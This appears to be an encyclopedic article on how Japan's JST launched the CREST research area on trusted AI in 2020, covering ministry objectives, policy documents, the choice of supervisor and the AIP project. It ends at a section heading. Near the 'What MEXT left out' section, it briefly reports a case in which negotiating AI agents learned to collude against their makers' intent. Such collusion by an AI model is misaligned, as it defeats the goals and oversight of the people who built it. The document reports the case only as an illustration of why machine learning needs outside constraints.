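# JST CREST "Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems": Origins and Launch in 2020

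## How Japan funds strategic research, and its AI policy in 2019

Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems (信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術) is a Japanese public research programme on artificial intelligence that people can rely on. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding body, runs it as a "research area" within CREST, its programme for team research. A research area is a themed group of projects with its own head, advisers and calls for proposals. JST decided on the area and its head on 13 April 2020, according to its notice of that year's new research areas, *令和2年度戦略的創造研究推進事業における新規発足研究領域及び研究総括の設定について* (2020). The head, or research supervisor, is Akiko Aizawa, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics who works on the computer analysis of text.

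Teams started work in three rounds, in 2020, 2021 and 2022. On the area's home page, *Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems*, JST describes the aim as AI "that humans can use widely and safely in society". The area is part of the AIP project, a larger government effort on AI, big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity.

The research area resulted from the Japanese government's standing procedure for turning policy into research grants and from two 2019 policy documents.

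### From the ministry to the research team

The funding process starts with the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), which sets "strategic objectives" (戦略目標). JST's *Outline of Strategic Basic Research Programs* traces these objectives to national science policy and to social and economic needs. Each objective is a document of a few pages that describes what the research should achieve and the society it is meant to help bring about, gives examples of suitable projects, and quotes the government decisions behind it. MEXT set five objectives for fiscal 2020. One was "Trusted AI", and the other four covered the arrangement of atoms and molecules, new information devices, plant molecules, and the inner workings of cells.

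JST decides how to pursue the objectives but does not choose them. It creates research areas under each objective and appoints a supervisor for each area. Before it does so, program directors from universities, research institutes and business meet to review the proposed area and supervisor. According to JST, they ask whether the area suits the objective and will draw many good proposals. They also ask whether the supervisor has foresight, experience of managing research, the trust of researchers in the field and the ability to judge fairly.

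The supervisor manages the research area as well as chairing its selection panel. JST likens the area to a research institute with the supervisor as its director, though the members stay at their own universities and companies and the arrangement lasts for a fixed period. Researchers who win a grant must follow the supervisor's management policy and keep in regular contact with the area's advisers.

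Applicants become involved only at this point, when JST publishes a call together with the supervisor's policy for the area. Researchers submit written proposals, the supervisor and advisers read them and interview a shortlist, and JST makes the final selection based on the results. Under the criteria that JST (2021) published for CREST, a proposal must contribute to the strategic objective and also fit the purpose of the research area, however good the science. The wording that officials choose for an objective therefore becomes, some months later, a condition that applicants have to meet.

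JST can fund work on one objective through several schemes, which differ mainly in whom they fund. CREST, which JST founded in 1995, funds teams in which a principal investigator at a Japanese institution leads several research groups for up to five and a half years. PRESTO (さきがけ, Sakigake) funds individuals to pursue their own original ideas for up to three and a half years, and brings them together with people from other fields at "camp-style" meetings. ACT-X, which JST added in 2019, funds early-career researchers. Applicants with a doctorate must have earned it less than eight years ago, and graduate students may also apply.

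ACT-X also had the highest acceptance rate of the three schemes in 2020. According to JST, it accepted 94 of 377 applicants (about 25 per cent), while PRESTO accepted 167 of 1,502 (about 11 per cent) and CREST 66 of 741 (about 9 per cent). The "Trusted AI" objective led to Aizawa's CREST area, a PRESTO area, and an ACT-X area that also drew on five other objectives. The schemes are still running, and JST (2026) invited proposals in 12 CREST, 15 PRESTO and 4 ACT-X areas.

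### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

MEXT built the "Trusted AI" objective on two earlier government documents. The first, from March 2019, is the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (人間中心のAI社会原則). A 25-person panel under Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, proposed the principles to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a government body that coordinates science policy across ministries. The panel's members came from universities, national laboratories, law, medicine and companies such as Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. One of them, the AI and robotics researcher Yasuo Kuniyoshi, became supervisor of JST's new ACT-X area on AI a year later.

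The panel started from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. To realise them, it set out seven principles addressed to society at large, and especially to lawmakers and public administration.

1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe fundamental human rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
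3. Privacy protection: AI that uses personal data must not harm anyone's freedom, dignity or equality, and individuals should have a real part in managing their data.
4. Security: society should weigh the benefits of AI against the new risks, and should not depend on one or a few kinds of AI.
5. Fair competition: countries and companies that hold most of the AI resources must not use that position to collect data unfairly.
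6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI should not discriminate without justification, and people should get explanations that suit the use and the situation.
7. Innovation: universities, companies and governments should work together across borders, and the government should remove regulatory obstacles.

Much of this is social policy, but some of the principles imply technical work. Under security, the panel asked for research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI. Under the sixth principle, it asked for a mechanism to ensure trust in AI and in the data and algorithms behind it. Under innovation, it asked for methods to confirm the quality and reliability of AI, as part of an "AI engineering" that would cover development, testing and operation. The panel made these requests for trust and quality separately, three months before the government joined the two in a single phrase.

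### "Trusted Quality AI" in the AI Strategy 2019

The second document, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), followed on 11 June. It is a plan for education, research and industrial use, and its tone is anxious. The Council wrote that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere were fighting for supremacy, that Japan had fallen behind, and that the country could no longer carry out the whole range of AI research by itself. Its answer was to aim for the front rank in "real-world industries" such as medicine, agriculture, logistics and manufacturing equipment, where value comes from dealing with people, nature and hardware and not from online services alone. (Anyone looking up the text should know that the Council also set four "strategic objectives" of its own there, using the same Japanese term. They are broad national aims, separate from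 the objectives that MEXT sets for JST.)

The phrase "Trusted Quality AI" appears in the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), in the chapter on rebuilding Japan's research system. The Council named two pillars for research: AI for the real-world domain, and AI for inclusion, meaning technology that helps people with diverse needs take part in society. As a basis for both, Japan had to establish the techniques and operating know-how for developing 信頼される高品質なAI, literally "high-quality AI that is trusted". The government's tentative English translation, "AI with a high and reliable level of quality", keeps the idea of quality but mostly loses that of trust. Both the Japanese original and the translation add the English phrase "Trusted Quality AI", which is the form that remained in use.

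The Council said it wanted such AI to reflect the ideas of the Social Principles and to help Japan establish a competitive advantage.

The Council gave both reasons in one sentence and did not estimate the advantage. Elsewhere in the strategy, it noted that Japanese companies already had a large presence in real-world industries, which helps explain the commercial reason. An error in a factory or a hospital can injure someone, so buyers there presumably have more reason to pay for proven quality than users of a search engine do. The Council did not state this last point, but it is a fairly natural inference.

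Later in the same chapter, "Trusted Quality AI" is the name of one of the four parts of the Council's core research programme, "AI Core". The other three are basic theories and technologies, devices and architecture, and system components.

### The weaknesses of deep learning, as seen in 2019

The Council observed that recent AI relied mainly on machine learning, particularly deep learning. In deep learning, engineers give examples to a network made of many layers of simple calculations, rather than writing rules for the task. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its outputs match the examples. The two policy documents touch on four weaknesses of this kind of AI, and JST listed all four among its reasons for creating the research area.

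In 2019, a typical AI system did one job, such as sorting images or scoring applicants, and general-purpose chatbots had not yet reached the public. In an appendix to its strategy, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council gave the communications ministry until fiscal 2030 to develop a speech system that could brainstorm and make small talk with users.

One weakness was opacity, because a trained network produces an answer without a reason that a person can check. If a bank's system turns down a loan, the applicant cannot find out whether the reason was income, address or a typing error, and the bank's staff may not know either. *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*, a press summary by S&T Office Tokyo from the weeks before the principles came out, used lending and hiring as examples. The principles call for explanations of when AI is in use, where its data come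 from and what has been done to make sure its results are sound.

A network also learns any bias in its training examples. If a company trains a hiring tool on the records of past staff, most of whom were men, the tool may score women lower, and the company may never notice. The Cabinet Office text distinguishes statistical bias, bias caused by social conditions (as in the hiring tool), and bias that users introduce maliciously. Collecting more data of the same kind may correct statistical bias, but it will not correct bias that comes from a history of hiring mostly men.

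Unfamiliar inputs were another problem, because deep learning works best on inputs that resemble its training examples. A car's camera system trained only on clean road signs, for example, may misread one half covered by snow. The Cabinet Office text says that AI could not always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. It still predicts that AI will greatly improve safety, and concludes that society must keep weighing those gains against the new risks.

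The fourth weakness was the need for large amounts of labelled data, meaning examples to which people have attached the right answer by hand. To train a system that finds tumours, doctors may have to mark the tumours on thousands of scans, and for a rare disease that many scans may not exist. This was a problem for Japan because its plans relied on real-world industries, where, as the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council admitted, data are often inaccurate, incomplete and too few. The need for labels is less obviously a matter of trust, since a system that needs many of them can still deserve its users' confidence. The Council classed the problem under basic theory, not under Trusted Quality AI.

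The appendix to the strategy lists tasks that address these worries, each with a responsible ministry and a target year. In the table below, METI is the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The match between weaknesses and tasks is approximate, especially for unfamiliar cases, which the Council did not treat as a single problem.

| Weakness | Task in the strategy | Part of "AI Core" | Ministry | Target (fiscal year) |
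|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions | Make the grounds for deep learning's results understandable | Trusted Quality AI | MEXT, METI | 2025 |
| Bias | Remove bias from data, algorithms and operation | Trusted Quality AI | MEXT | 2025 |
| Unfamiliar cases | Define the range of an AI's purpose and assess its quality within that range | Trusted Quality AI | METI | 2025 |
| Unfamiliar cases | Develop AI that understands context and copes with unexpected events | System components | METI | 2030 |
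| Need for labelled data | Learn accurately without complete labels | Basic theories and technologies | MEXT | 2024 |

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council listed one further task under Trusted Quality AI, protecting privacy so that personal data can circulate, and assigned it to MEXT with a target of fiscal 2025. This made MEXT responsible for three of the four tasks under that heading, one of them jointly with METI. The Council did not specify a funding scheme for any of the four.

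## How the ministry arrived at the "Trusted AI" objective

The AI Strategy 2019 gave MEXT research tasks on trusted AI, with target years, but no scheme to fund them. The ministry could fund them through the strategic objectives it sets for JST each year, and "Trusted AI" (信頼されるAI) became one of the five objectives for fiscal 2020. MEXT described the objective in a four-page document, which JST annexed to its notice of the new research areas. That document is the main evidence for what the ministry wanted and how it made its choice.

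### From publication data to a formal notice

In July 2019 a subcommittee that advises MEXT on basic research adopted a guideline for choosing objectives, which is annexed to its draft report of that month, *戦略的創造研究推進事業（新技術シーズ創出）の充実・強化に向けて* (MEXT, 2019). *戦略目標の策定について* (MEXT, 2019), a set of slides for the same subcommittee, lists the steps then in use. Officials started with data on grants and publications, took in reports from JST's think tank and a survey of researchers, and then held a workshop and heard from experts before the ministry decided. The slides compare this with the European Commission's procedure, which includes a public consultation that the Japanese list lacks, so the choice was left to officials and specialists.

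In the seventh section of the objective, MEXT described how it applied the procedure to "Trusted AI". Officials analysed the national database of research grants and databases of published papers to see what researchers were working on. They then asked experts which research trends deserved attention. These experts came from a network run by the government's science policy institute, from the medical research agency AMED, and from JST's Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS). After interviews with other specialists, the ministry concluded that Japan needed basic technologies to make AI reliable. It named the trend "technologies supporting the reliability of AI in a human-centred society".

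In December 2019 MEXT and JST held a workshop on this trend, where people from universities and industry discussed how AI would develop and what techniques would keep it reliable. MEXT drew on the discussion to write the objective. It had held the workshops for the year's other four objectives a month earlier.

MEXT gave JST formal notice of all five objectives on 9 March 2020.

The official account gives little detail. Its passage on databases and the survey is nearly identical in all five objectives. MEXT did not give the survey's results or name the workshop's participants, so readers cannot tell which competing topics it rejected or who argued for this one.

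### CRDS and AI quality before the launch

CRDS, a public think tank inside JST, had been working on the subject for some time. Its "strategic proposals" recommend research for the state to support. In December 2018 it published *AI応用システムの安全性・信頼性を確保する新世代ソフトウェア工学の確立*, which called for a new kind of software engineering to make AI systems safe and reliable.

One of its fellows, Toshikazu Fukushima, explained the reasoning at a press briefing on 22 January 2020, between the December workshop and the formal notice. *人間中心社会に向けたAI研究開発の潮流* (Fukushima, 2020) points out that engineers of ordinary software write down what the program should do and test each part against that specification. A machine learning system has no such specification because it takes its rules from examples. Adding a single example can change its behaviour everywhere, and nobody can list all the cases that a test should cover.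 Fukushima gave the example of a Volvo system for detecting large animals on the road, which recognised deer but not kangaroos.

Fukushima named six problems that needed more technical work. Four concerned AI systems themselves: opaque decisions, bias, vulnerability to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and the lack of a settled way to assure quality. The other two were fake video and the use of social media to steer opinion, which threaten people's ability to make up their own minds. He ended the briefing with another line of research, a "fourth generation" of AI that would combine deep learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. He had given a talk on safe, high-quality AI as a Japanese strength the previous summer (Fukushima 2019, in *人間中心AI社会に向けた研究開発の潮流*), so these ideas predate the December workshop.

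JST (2022) later grouped CRDS's AI proposals under three headings: AI software engineering, support for decisions and consensus, and fourth-generation AI. The three targets in MEXT's objective cover largely the same topics. CRDS also had a regular channel to the ministry. *深層学習と知識・記号推論の融合によるAI基盤技術の発展*, JST's report on a workshop that CRDS held on 30 January 2020, describes CRDS's surveys and proposals as input for policy at MEXT and the Cabinet Office.

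MEXT did not say that the "Trusted AI" objective came from CRDS. In each of the year's other four objectives, the ministry cited a CRDS workshop, proposal or recommendation as something it had used, but in "Trusted AI" it mentioned CRDS only as one of the groups it surveyed. JST's *AIソフトウェア工学* (2021), in which CRDS reviewed the field, lists the objective among other government projects and does not claim credit for it. For one of the three themes, the timing also weakens the case for CRDS's influence, since CRDS published its proposal on fourth-generation AI, JST's *Research and Development on the Fourth Generation of AI* (2020), only in March 2020, the month of the formal notice. CRDS staff may have put their ideas forward in the survey, or both bodies may have been listening to the same researchers.

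### The problem and the three targets

MEXT started from the weaknesses of deep learning described in the previous section and added a problem with data, which its English summary, *Trusted AI*, describes as "the distribution of fake information and data falsification". This problem is different from the others because a transparent, fair and robust system can still give bad answers if someone has tampered with its data, and fake news can mislead people who don't use AI.

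The three targets follow from this. For each, MEXT gave examples of the research it expected and listed Japanese programmes that already touched on the subject.

| Target | Example topics | Related Japanese programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome the limits of current AI | New principles based on the human brain and cognitive development; deep learning combined with reasoning and planning; AI that learns from contact with the real world, without masses of labelled data | A grant project on AI and brain science; CREST "Intelligent information processing" |
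| Make AI systems reliable and safe | AI that can explain the grounds for its judgements; AI that copes with unforeseen cases and changing conditions; assurance of safety and quality for whole systems, including those built on new principles | NEDO's work on AI reliability; JST's Mirai programme |
| Make data reliable and support decisions and consensus | Detection of fake news, fake video and tampered data; tools that help people decide and agree quickly, on their own initiative and with conviction | CREST "Symbiotic interaction"; PRESTO "Social information infrastructure"; CREST "Intelligent information processing"; JST's Mirai programme |

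In its problem statement, MEXT named fairness as one of the issues with deep learning, but none of the eight example topics deals with bias. The list was not exhaustive, and a project on bias would fit under the second target, but researchers would have found more encouragement to work on explanation or fake video.

The third target extends the objective furthest beyond computing. A tool that helps a town agree on a plan may use AI, but its success depends on whether residents accept the result, which is as much a question for social science as for computing. MEXT included this target because of the ideal of a human-centred society, in which people make their own decisions.

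MEXT also described four future societies that the research should help bring about. In the first, AI systems are safe enough for people to use in all sorts of settings without worry. In the second, AI understands what people intend and supports their daily lives accordingly. In the third, information is reliable enough for people to make up their own minds and reach agreement. In the fourth, AI systems become easier to develop and run, their reliability and quality become a Japanese strength, and the industry that applies AI grows.

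MEXT's vision for industry repeated the commercial hope in the AI Strategy 2019, which business had voiced earlier. According to JST, the business federation Keidanren presented the concept of "Trusted Quality AI" in February 2019, four months before the government adopted it. The subtitle of Fukushima's briefing also proposed making safe, high-quality AI a source of Japanese competitiveness. MEXT did not explain how basic research would lead to sales, and set no numerical target for market share or exports.

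### Why repairs to deep learning would not be enough

By 2019 Japanese companies and researchers had begun to address these problems within existing AI technology. The QA4AI consortium, for example, published guidelines in May 2019 for checking the quality of AI products, with checklists on data, models, whole systems, the development process and customers' expectations. MEXT acknowledged such efforts and called measures for current AI urgent. But it held that AI itself also had to change, because the limits of the present technology hindered trusted AI. At the end of the objective, it gave an example of the kind of principle it wanted, "the integration of pattern processing and symbol processing".

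Deep learning does pattern processing, which means it generalises from examples. Symbol processing draws conclusions step by step from explicit facts and rules, such as "a driver must stop at a red light". Joining the two is attractive because each could make up for what the other lacks. For example, a neural network could recognise the light in a camera image, and a rule that anyone can read and correct would then determine what to do.

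The objective asserts this with little argument, but Fukushima gave one. Deep learning gained accuracy from ever more data, up to 300 million images in one experiment, and the newest language systems were costly to train (about 6,900 dollars a run for BERT, and at least 61,000 for its successor XLNet). It was also opaque, struggled with unfamiliar cases, and had no natural place for rules from outside the data, such as laws, customs or the government's own AI principles.

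Methods for repairing existing AI were making progress, which was an argument against waiting for a new kind. LIME, a method in Fukushima's slides, explains a single decision by making many small changes to the input and recording which ones affect the answer. Another approach, from a research programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, monitors the learned component and triggers a countermeasure, such as stopping the system, when its behaviour leaves the expected range. Neither requires a new theory of AI, but both have limits. JST later noted that explanations like LIME's are approximations and that it may be possible to construct deceptive ones. A monitor can make a machine stop safely, but it doesn't improve the machine's decisions.

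MEXT's preference for new principles was therefore reasonable, but its success was uncertain. Earlier symbolic systems had disappointed, and DARPA, which had funded many of them, described that generation as "fragile and limited". The large language models that transformed AI a few years later came mainly from training deep networks on much more data, most of it unlabelled. These models greatly reduced the need for hand-labelled examples, one of the weaknesses MEXT had hoped new principles would overcome.

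New principles could also create new difficulties. Fukushima warned that existing tests assumed a finished model, and that a system that kept learning in use would be far harder to keep safe. MEXT allowed for this by including in its second target ways to assure the quality of the new AI sought under the first.

### Programmes in Japan, the United States and Europe

Japan already funded work in each of the three areas, but through separate programmes. NEDO, a funding agency for industrial technology, and JST's Mirai programme, which supports research aimed at practical use, had both made explainable AI and quality assurance main subjects in fiscal 2019. JST counted seven NEDO projects on explanation and one on quality that year. MEXT added a single heading for work on new forms of AI, reliable systems and trustworthy information, with an emphasis on basic research.

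Of the research abroad, MEXT looked most closely at DARPA's. It reported that the agency had put about 8 billion yen (roughly 70 million dollars at the time) into "Explainable AI" from 2017, and was also funding research on detecting fake video. According to JST, DARPA wanted Explainable AI to help soldiers understand, trust and manage AI partners. A system that identified an enemy in an image might highlight the outline of a gun to show why, and a drone would have to show the reason for its next move. These techniques overlap with what MEXT wanted, though the users are very different.

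The ministry also cited AI Next, a campaign DARPA announced in 2018, at more than $2 billion. Akiko Aizawa, the supervisor of the CREST area, later gave the figure as more than $200 million in her slides for applicants, *CREST「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究総括説明* (Aizawa, 2022). MEXT's figure is correct, since DARPA (2018) announced "more than $2 billion" and the agency's timeline, *AI Next*, repeats it. However, MEXT wrote as if DARPA had made the investment in 2018, when the agency was announcing spending over several years. The sum also included programmes already under way, so it does not measure new money for trusted AI.

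DARPA's view of the problem was close to MEXT's. Its director, Steven Walker, said that machines' "training must cover every eventuality, which is not only costly, but ultimately impossible". The agency responded by pursuing a "third wave" of AI that could recognise new situations and adapt to them.

MEXT also cited the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission issued in April 2019. The guidelines set out what AI should be like and, unlike the DARPA programmes, did not fund research. The ministry added that the EU had already run joint research calls covering trusted AI and, like Japan, emphasised safety, reliability and privacy. MEXT recommended international cooperation where necessary but did not name a partner.

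### What MEXT left out

MEXT did not define "trusted" or propose a way to measure it. In the objective, the word covers several things, from a system's resistance to unexpected inputs to a user's feeling of being convinced. A system can have some of these without the others; for example, a persuasive explanation may make users confident in a wrong answer.

The ministry also wrote nothing about humans losing control of AI, the misuse of powerful models or catastrophic risk. The only abuses it named were fakes and data tampering. Fukushima's longer list of public concerns in January included surveillance, military use and the misuse of AI in general, but he did not put these among the six problems that needed more technical work.

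Fukushima mentioned one case that bears on control. Researchers had trained automated agents to negotiate, and the agents learned to do well by colluding, which their makers would presumably have ruled out. He used the case to show that machine learning needs constraints from outside its data. The closest counterpart in the objective is the request for quality assurance in AI that keeps learning, which MEXT presented as an engineering task.

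## How JST built the research area inside the AIP project

By the time MEXT formally notified JST of the "Trusted AI" objective on 9 March 2020, JST had been preparing for about five months. MEXT had begun sharing information with JST in October 2019, while it was still working out the year's objectives. JST then began surveying research trends and academic societies, and 55 of its staff interviewed 232 outside experts. The figure of 232 covers all of that year's objectives and may count some people twice. JST gave no separate figure for AI.

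To find these people, JST searched databases of researchers and papers, including a directory of about 300,000 researchers in Japan. It also checked its own records of past grantees and evaluators. Each objective had an assigned program director who followed the work. After the formal notice, JST surveyed the field further, and on 27 March seven program directors met to assess the proposed areas and supervisors. JST made its decision on 13 April.

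Only 18 days passed between the notice and the meeting, so JST must have done most of the design beforehand. Its survey also overlapped with the joint workshop of December 2019. The ministry and JST seem to have done much of their work in parallel, although formally the ministry sets a goal first and JST then works out how to reach it.

### Why JST chose Akiko Aizawa

The program directors assessed Aizawa against JST's usual criteria for a supervisor. On foresight, they cited her work on information retrieval, statistical models of text and the detection of duplicate records in large databases. They called her one of the top scientists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and took her time as a visiting researcher at the University of Illinois as a sign that she knew the field abroad. On management, she had been deputy director of the National Institute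 of Informatics, a co-investigator in an earlier CREST project and an adviser to other CREST and PRESTO areas. On trust and fairness, they cited her service to Japan's two main societies in the field, where she had edited a journal for one and chaired the conference programme committee of the other.

The directors chose an experienced organiser from a neighbouring field, and none of these reasons concerns trust or safety in AI as a research subject. The choice is understandable, since one of the area's goals was to create a new research community.

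Aizawa recruited twelve advisers, ten from technical fields and two from AI law and ethics. JST's mid-term review (2025) called the group well balanced but suggested that she also seek advice from sociologists, policy practitioners, company researchers and experts in AI quality assurance.

### From three targets to three pillars

JST gave the area three "pillars", one for each of the ministry's targets. The program directors wrote that the pillars corresponded to the targets but did not comment on the differences in wording between them.

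| MEXT's target | JST's pillar for the CREST area |
|---|---|
| New technology that overcomes the limits of current AI | New AI technology, developing or transforming what exists, to realise "Trusted AI" |
| Technology to ensure the reliability and safety of AI systems | Technology to ensure the reliability and safety that society expects of AI systems |
| Technology to make data reliable and to support decisions and consensus | Technology to make data reliable for a human-centred AI society and to support people's own decisions |

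JST took most of the new words in the headings from elsewhere in the ministry's objective. MEXT had already written there about "development and innovation" in AI, meeting society's demands, and decisions that people make on their own initiative.

The change matters most in the first pillar, where applicants no longer have to overcome the limits of current AI. A project that improved deep learning without replacing it could fit there more easily. In the second pillar, the added words make society's expectations the standard, so a team cannot simply choose a measure that suits its method. The third heading no longer includes "consensus", but the word remains among the example topics.

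MEXT had listed eight topics, none of them on bias. Aizawa's 2022 call for proposals kept all eight, slightly reworded, and added a ninth on data processing, which included removing bias and anonymizing personal data.

### Defining trust, and other wider aims

MEXT had not defined "trusted", and JST made the definition part of the research. The area's members were to work out what reliability and safety mean for human-centred AI and how to evaluate them. They would then develop technology that would let a whole AI system, not just one component, meet the resulting requirements. JST also wanted the area to create a new research community and raise Japan's standing in AI research.

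Trusted AI proved difficult to define. In November 2023, three years after the first teams started, the area's advisers remarked that some projects had not shown what they meant by the term. Aizawa responded by holding two sessions in 2024 in which team leaders and advisers discussed the definition in mixed groups. According to her report for the mid-term review (2025), participants in the first discussion misunderstood each other because some teams listed only performance requirements for the AI. Those teams had not distinguished the person who trusts from the system that person is asked to trust.

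The area then adopted a distinction between trustworthiness and trust from Toshikazu Fukushima, the CRDS fellow who had briefed the press in January 2020. In his model, trustworthiness is a quality of the AI that data can confirm, while trust is a person's judgement, which data may not support. Doctors can therefore distrust an accurate diagnostic tool or trust a poor one. Aizawa added that the two are hard to separate in practice, because people sometimes trust systems that serve as social infrastructure mainly for their performance. In 2025, the reviewers found that a few parts of the area were still based on the assumption that better quality would lead people to trust AI.

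The plan had been to build a community, but Aizawa wrote that within about two years of the launch, AI risk and quality had become urgent international questions and the activity around them had grown far beyond the scale of one research area. She judged that Japan in 2025 was not in a position to lead the world in AI, and that it first needed stronger basic research and people who could compete internationally.

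### The PRESTO and ACT-X areas

JST created a PRESTO area under the same objective because it thought the subject needed two kinds of research. Defining trustworthiness and combining separate techniques into a working system required people from several disciplines, whom CREST could fund as a team. PRESTO, which funds individuals, suited less settled ideas. JST hoped that bringing together young researchers from different fields would lead to new ideas and later collaborations.

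Hiroki Arimura, a professor at Hokkaido University, supervises the PRESTO area. He works on data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, and is known for methods that handle loosely structured material such as web pages. In JST's *The fundamental technologies for Trustworthy AI*, he asked for research that would state the problems of AI in new ways and not simply extend existing methods. "Retrofitting will not address these issues," he wrote. Designers should build in properties such as fairness, privacy and safety from the start. This was closer to the ministry's wish for new principles than the first pillar of the CREST area was. (Both areas use the same Japanese word, 信頼される. JST translates it as "trusted" in one title and "trustworthy" in the other, which are the two sides of Fukushima's distinction, presumably by accident.)

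Some people have roles in both areas. Hisashi Kashima of Kyoto University, for example, leads a CREST team, and JST's page for the PRESTO area lists him as an adviser. Everyday contact between the areas was more limited. Between 2021 and 2024, the CREST teams took turns giving twelve introductory seminars, which were open to PRESTO researchers. Aizawa's attendance figures add up to 431, of which PRESTO researchers account for only 33. Two seminars had no PRESTO attendees.

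The ACT-X area was less closely tied to the objective. Its supervisor, Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo, was to support young researchers who used AI to renew other disciplines, from the natural sciences to the humanities. JST set it up under six objectives, including ones on trust in AI, plant design, new materials and the internet of things, but its stated aims did not include trust in AI.

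### The AIP project and its two arms

All three areas belong to the AIP project, which MEXT began in April 2016. MEXT's *AIP: Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform Project* (2015) set out the ministry's budget request for the project in October 2015. The project was MEXT's contribution to a wider reorganisation. The government had created a Strategic Council for AI Technology, which, according to JST, came to manage five national research agencies under three ministries. MEXT said the project was meant to bring together leading research in information science and put it to use in society, through a new research centre and a network.

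The research centre, RIKEN AIP, was founded in April 2016 according to RIKEN AIP (2024), while MEXT gives January 2017, apparently the date it opened. In January 2020 it had 53 principal investigators and 110 full-time researchers, and part-time investigators linked it with universities around the country. One group works on general methods, another applies AI to science and social problems, and a third studies AI's effects on society. MEXT credits the third group with helping to lead the discussion that produced the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

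JST's AIP Network Lab is a grouping of research areas whose members work at their own institutions. In January 2020 it had 13 areas under the overall direction of Katsumi Emura, a fellow of the electronics company NEC. The Lab already included AI research before "Trusted AI" added more, although MEXT described RIKEN AIP as mainly responsible for AI and the Network Lab as the ministry's means of supporting big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity.

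MEXT subsidises RIKEN AIP directly, whereas JST receives a general operating grant and commissions research from universities and institutes. In its January 2020 slides, MEXT put the draft fiscal 2020 budget for the whole project at 9,197 million yen (roughly 85 million dollars at the time), slightly less than the year before. RIKEN AIP's share rose from 3,051 to 3,249 million yen, and JST's fell from 6,241 to 5,948 million. JST's figure is an estimate that covers only areas already running and excludes the new "Trusted AI" areas, so the fall does not show that JST cut its total spending on AI.

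### What RIKEN, NICT and AIST were already doing

Three national institutes were already doing AI research under the government's strategy, and MEXT had to explain why it needed another programme. Masashi Sugiyama, the director of RIKEN AIP, had described the institutes' roles in *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センターの挑戦* (Sugiyama, 2017). RIKEN AIP concentrated on mathematical foundations. AIST, under the economy ministry, worked on industrial applications, and NICT, under the communications ministry, specialised in language processing and brain research.

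In the "Trusted AI" objective, MEXT described the institutes' work as centred on machine learning theory and applied research. The new programme would seek AI based on different principles, such as combining pattern and symbol processing, and would need a broad range of basic research. MEXT asked the new researchers to coordinate with the institutes.

RIKEN AIP's research overlapped with Aizawa's area. In slides from January 2020, MEXT gave RIKEN AIP the task of strengthening its research on Trusted Quality AI, with explainable AI and robust machine learning as examples. Both also came under the second pillar of Aizawa's area. RIKEN's group on general methods was already looking for ways to solve problems that deep learning could not handle. The two programmes differed more clearly in how they were organised, since RIKEN AIP ran its own research under one director and JST opened a competition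 to researchers elsewhere.

The Network Lab had personal links to other research institutes. RIKEN AIP's deputy director, Naonori Ueda, supervised another of the lab's areas, and Aizawa's first advisers included one researcher from AIST and one from NICT.

### What membership meant in practice

The Network Lab gave the area access to events it would have struggled to organise itself. Each year from 2021 to 2024, its researchers took part in a workshop that JST held with ERCIM, a European consortium for computer science and mathematics. The first was online, and later ones were in France, Kyoto and Budapest. In July 2022, Aizawa and several colleagues went to a three-day meeting near Paris, where computer scientists and brain researchers discussed AI with scholars from the humanities and social sciences. One of the meeting's three panels was on AI and trust.

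Efforts to cooperate with the United States were less successful. The area began to explore cooperation with the National Science Foundation in June 2023, and two of its investigators attended an event at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. Aizawa reported that finding a suitable partner had been difficult.

For younger members, the main benefit was the AIP Challenge, which lets a junior researcher in a CREST team pursue a personal topic that contributes to the team's project and then present the results to researchers and supervisors from other areas. Young researchers in Aizawa's area won 47 AIP Challenge awards between 2021 and 2024, more than those in any other area, though this count does not measure what their projects achieved.

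### Cooperation between the teams

The 2025 reviewers rated the area "excellent" overall and said that its joint events had contributed greatly to international networks. They considered cooperation within the area important to the purpose of CREST but said it did not seem sufficient, while acknowledging that the area had started during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The pandemic made it harder to build links between projects, as all of the area's events were online at first. General meetings became partly face-to-face in 2022 and residential in 2023, while site visits stayed online to suit the advisers' schedules. But in November 2023 the advisers still reported weak links between some projects, and even between groups within the same project.

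The design probably explains part of this. JST asked for teams that already combined several disciplines, gave each its own leader and budget, and chose them in three annual rounds. A team could do everything it had promised without using another team's work. Aizawa's 2022 call recommended building a community within and beyond the area, but this gave busy research groups little incentive to do so. She later introduced remedies, including the mixed discussion groups and poster sessions in place of one-way progress reports, but by then the first teams had used more than half of their time.

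### The AIP project in 2026

MEXT had planned to support RIKEN AIP until the end of fiscal 2025, in March 2026. In that last year, the AIP project still had 10.55 billion yen in the Cabinet Office's list of AI spending. RIKEN AIP has continued past the planned end date, and its *About AIP* describes a "next phase" with three reorganised research groups, one of them on the mathematical foundations of machine learning. It is not clear whether MEXT has also renewed the AIP project as a whole. Aizawa's area is due to continue in any case, since JST's project database gives its term as fiscal 2020 to 2027.

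JST now has another CREST area, supervised by Kiyoshi Izumi, on a related subject, the systems needed for a society in which people and AI live and work together. *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）の戦略的創造研究推進事業2026年度研究提案募集に関するお知らせ* (JST, 2026), an advance notice of joint calls with France, includes the area but does not present it as a successor to Aizawa's.

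## What the calls asked for, what they paid and what was funded

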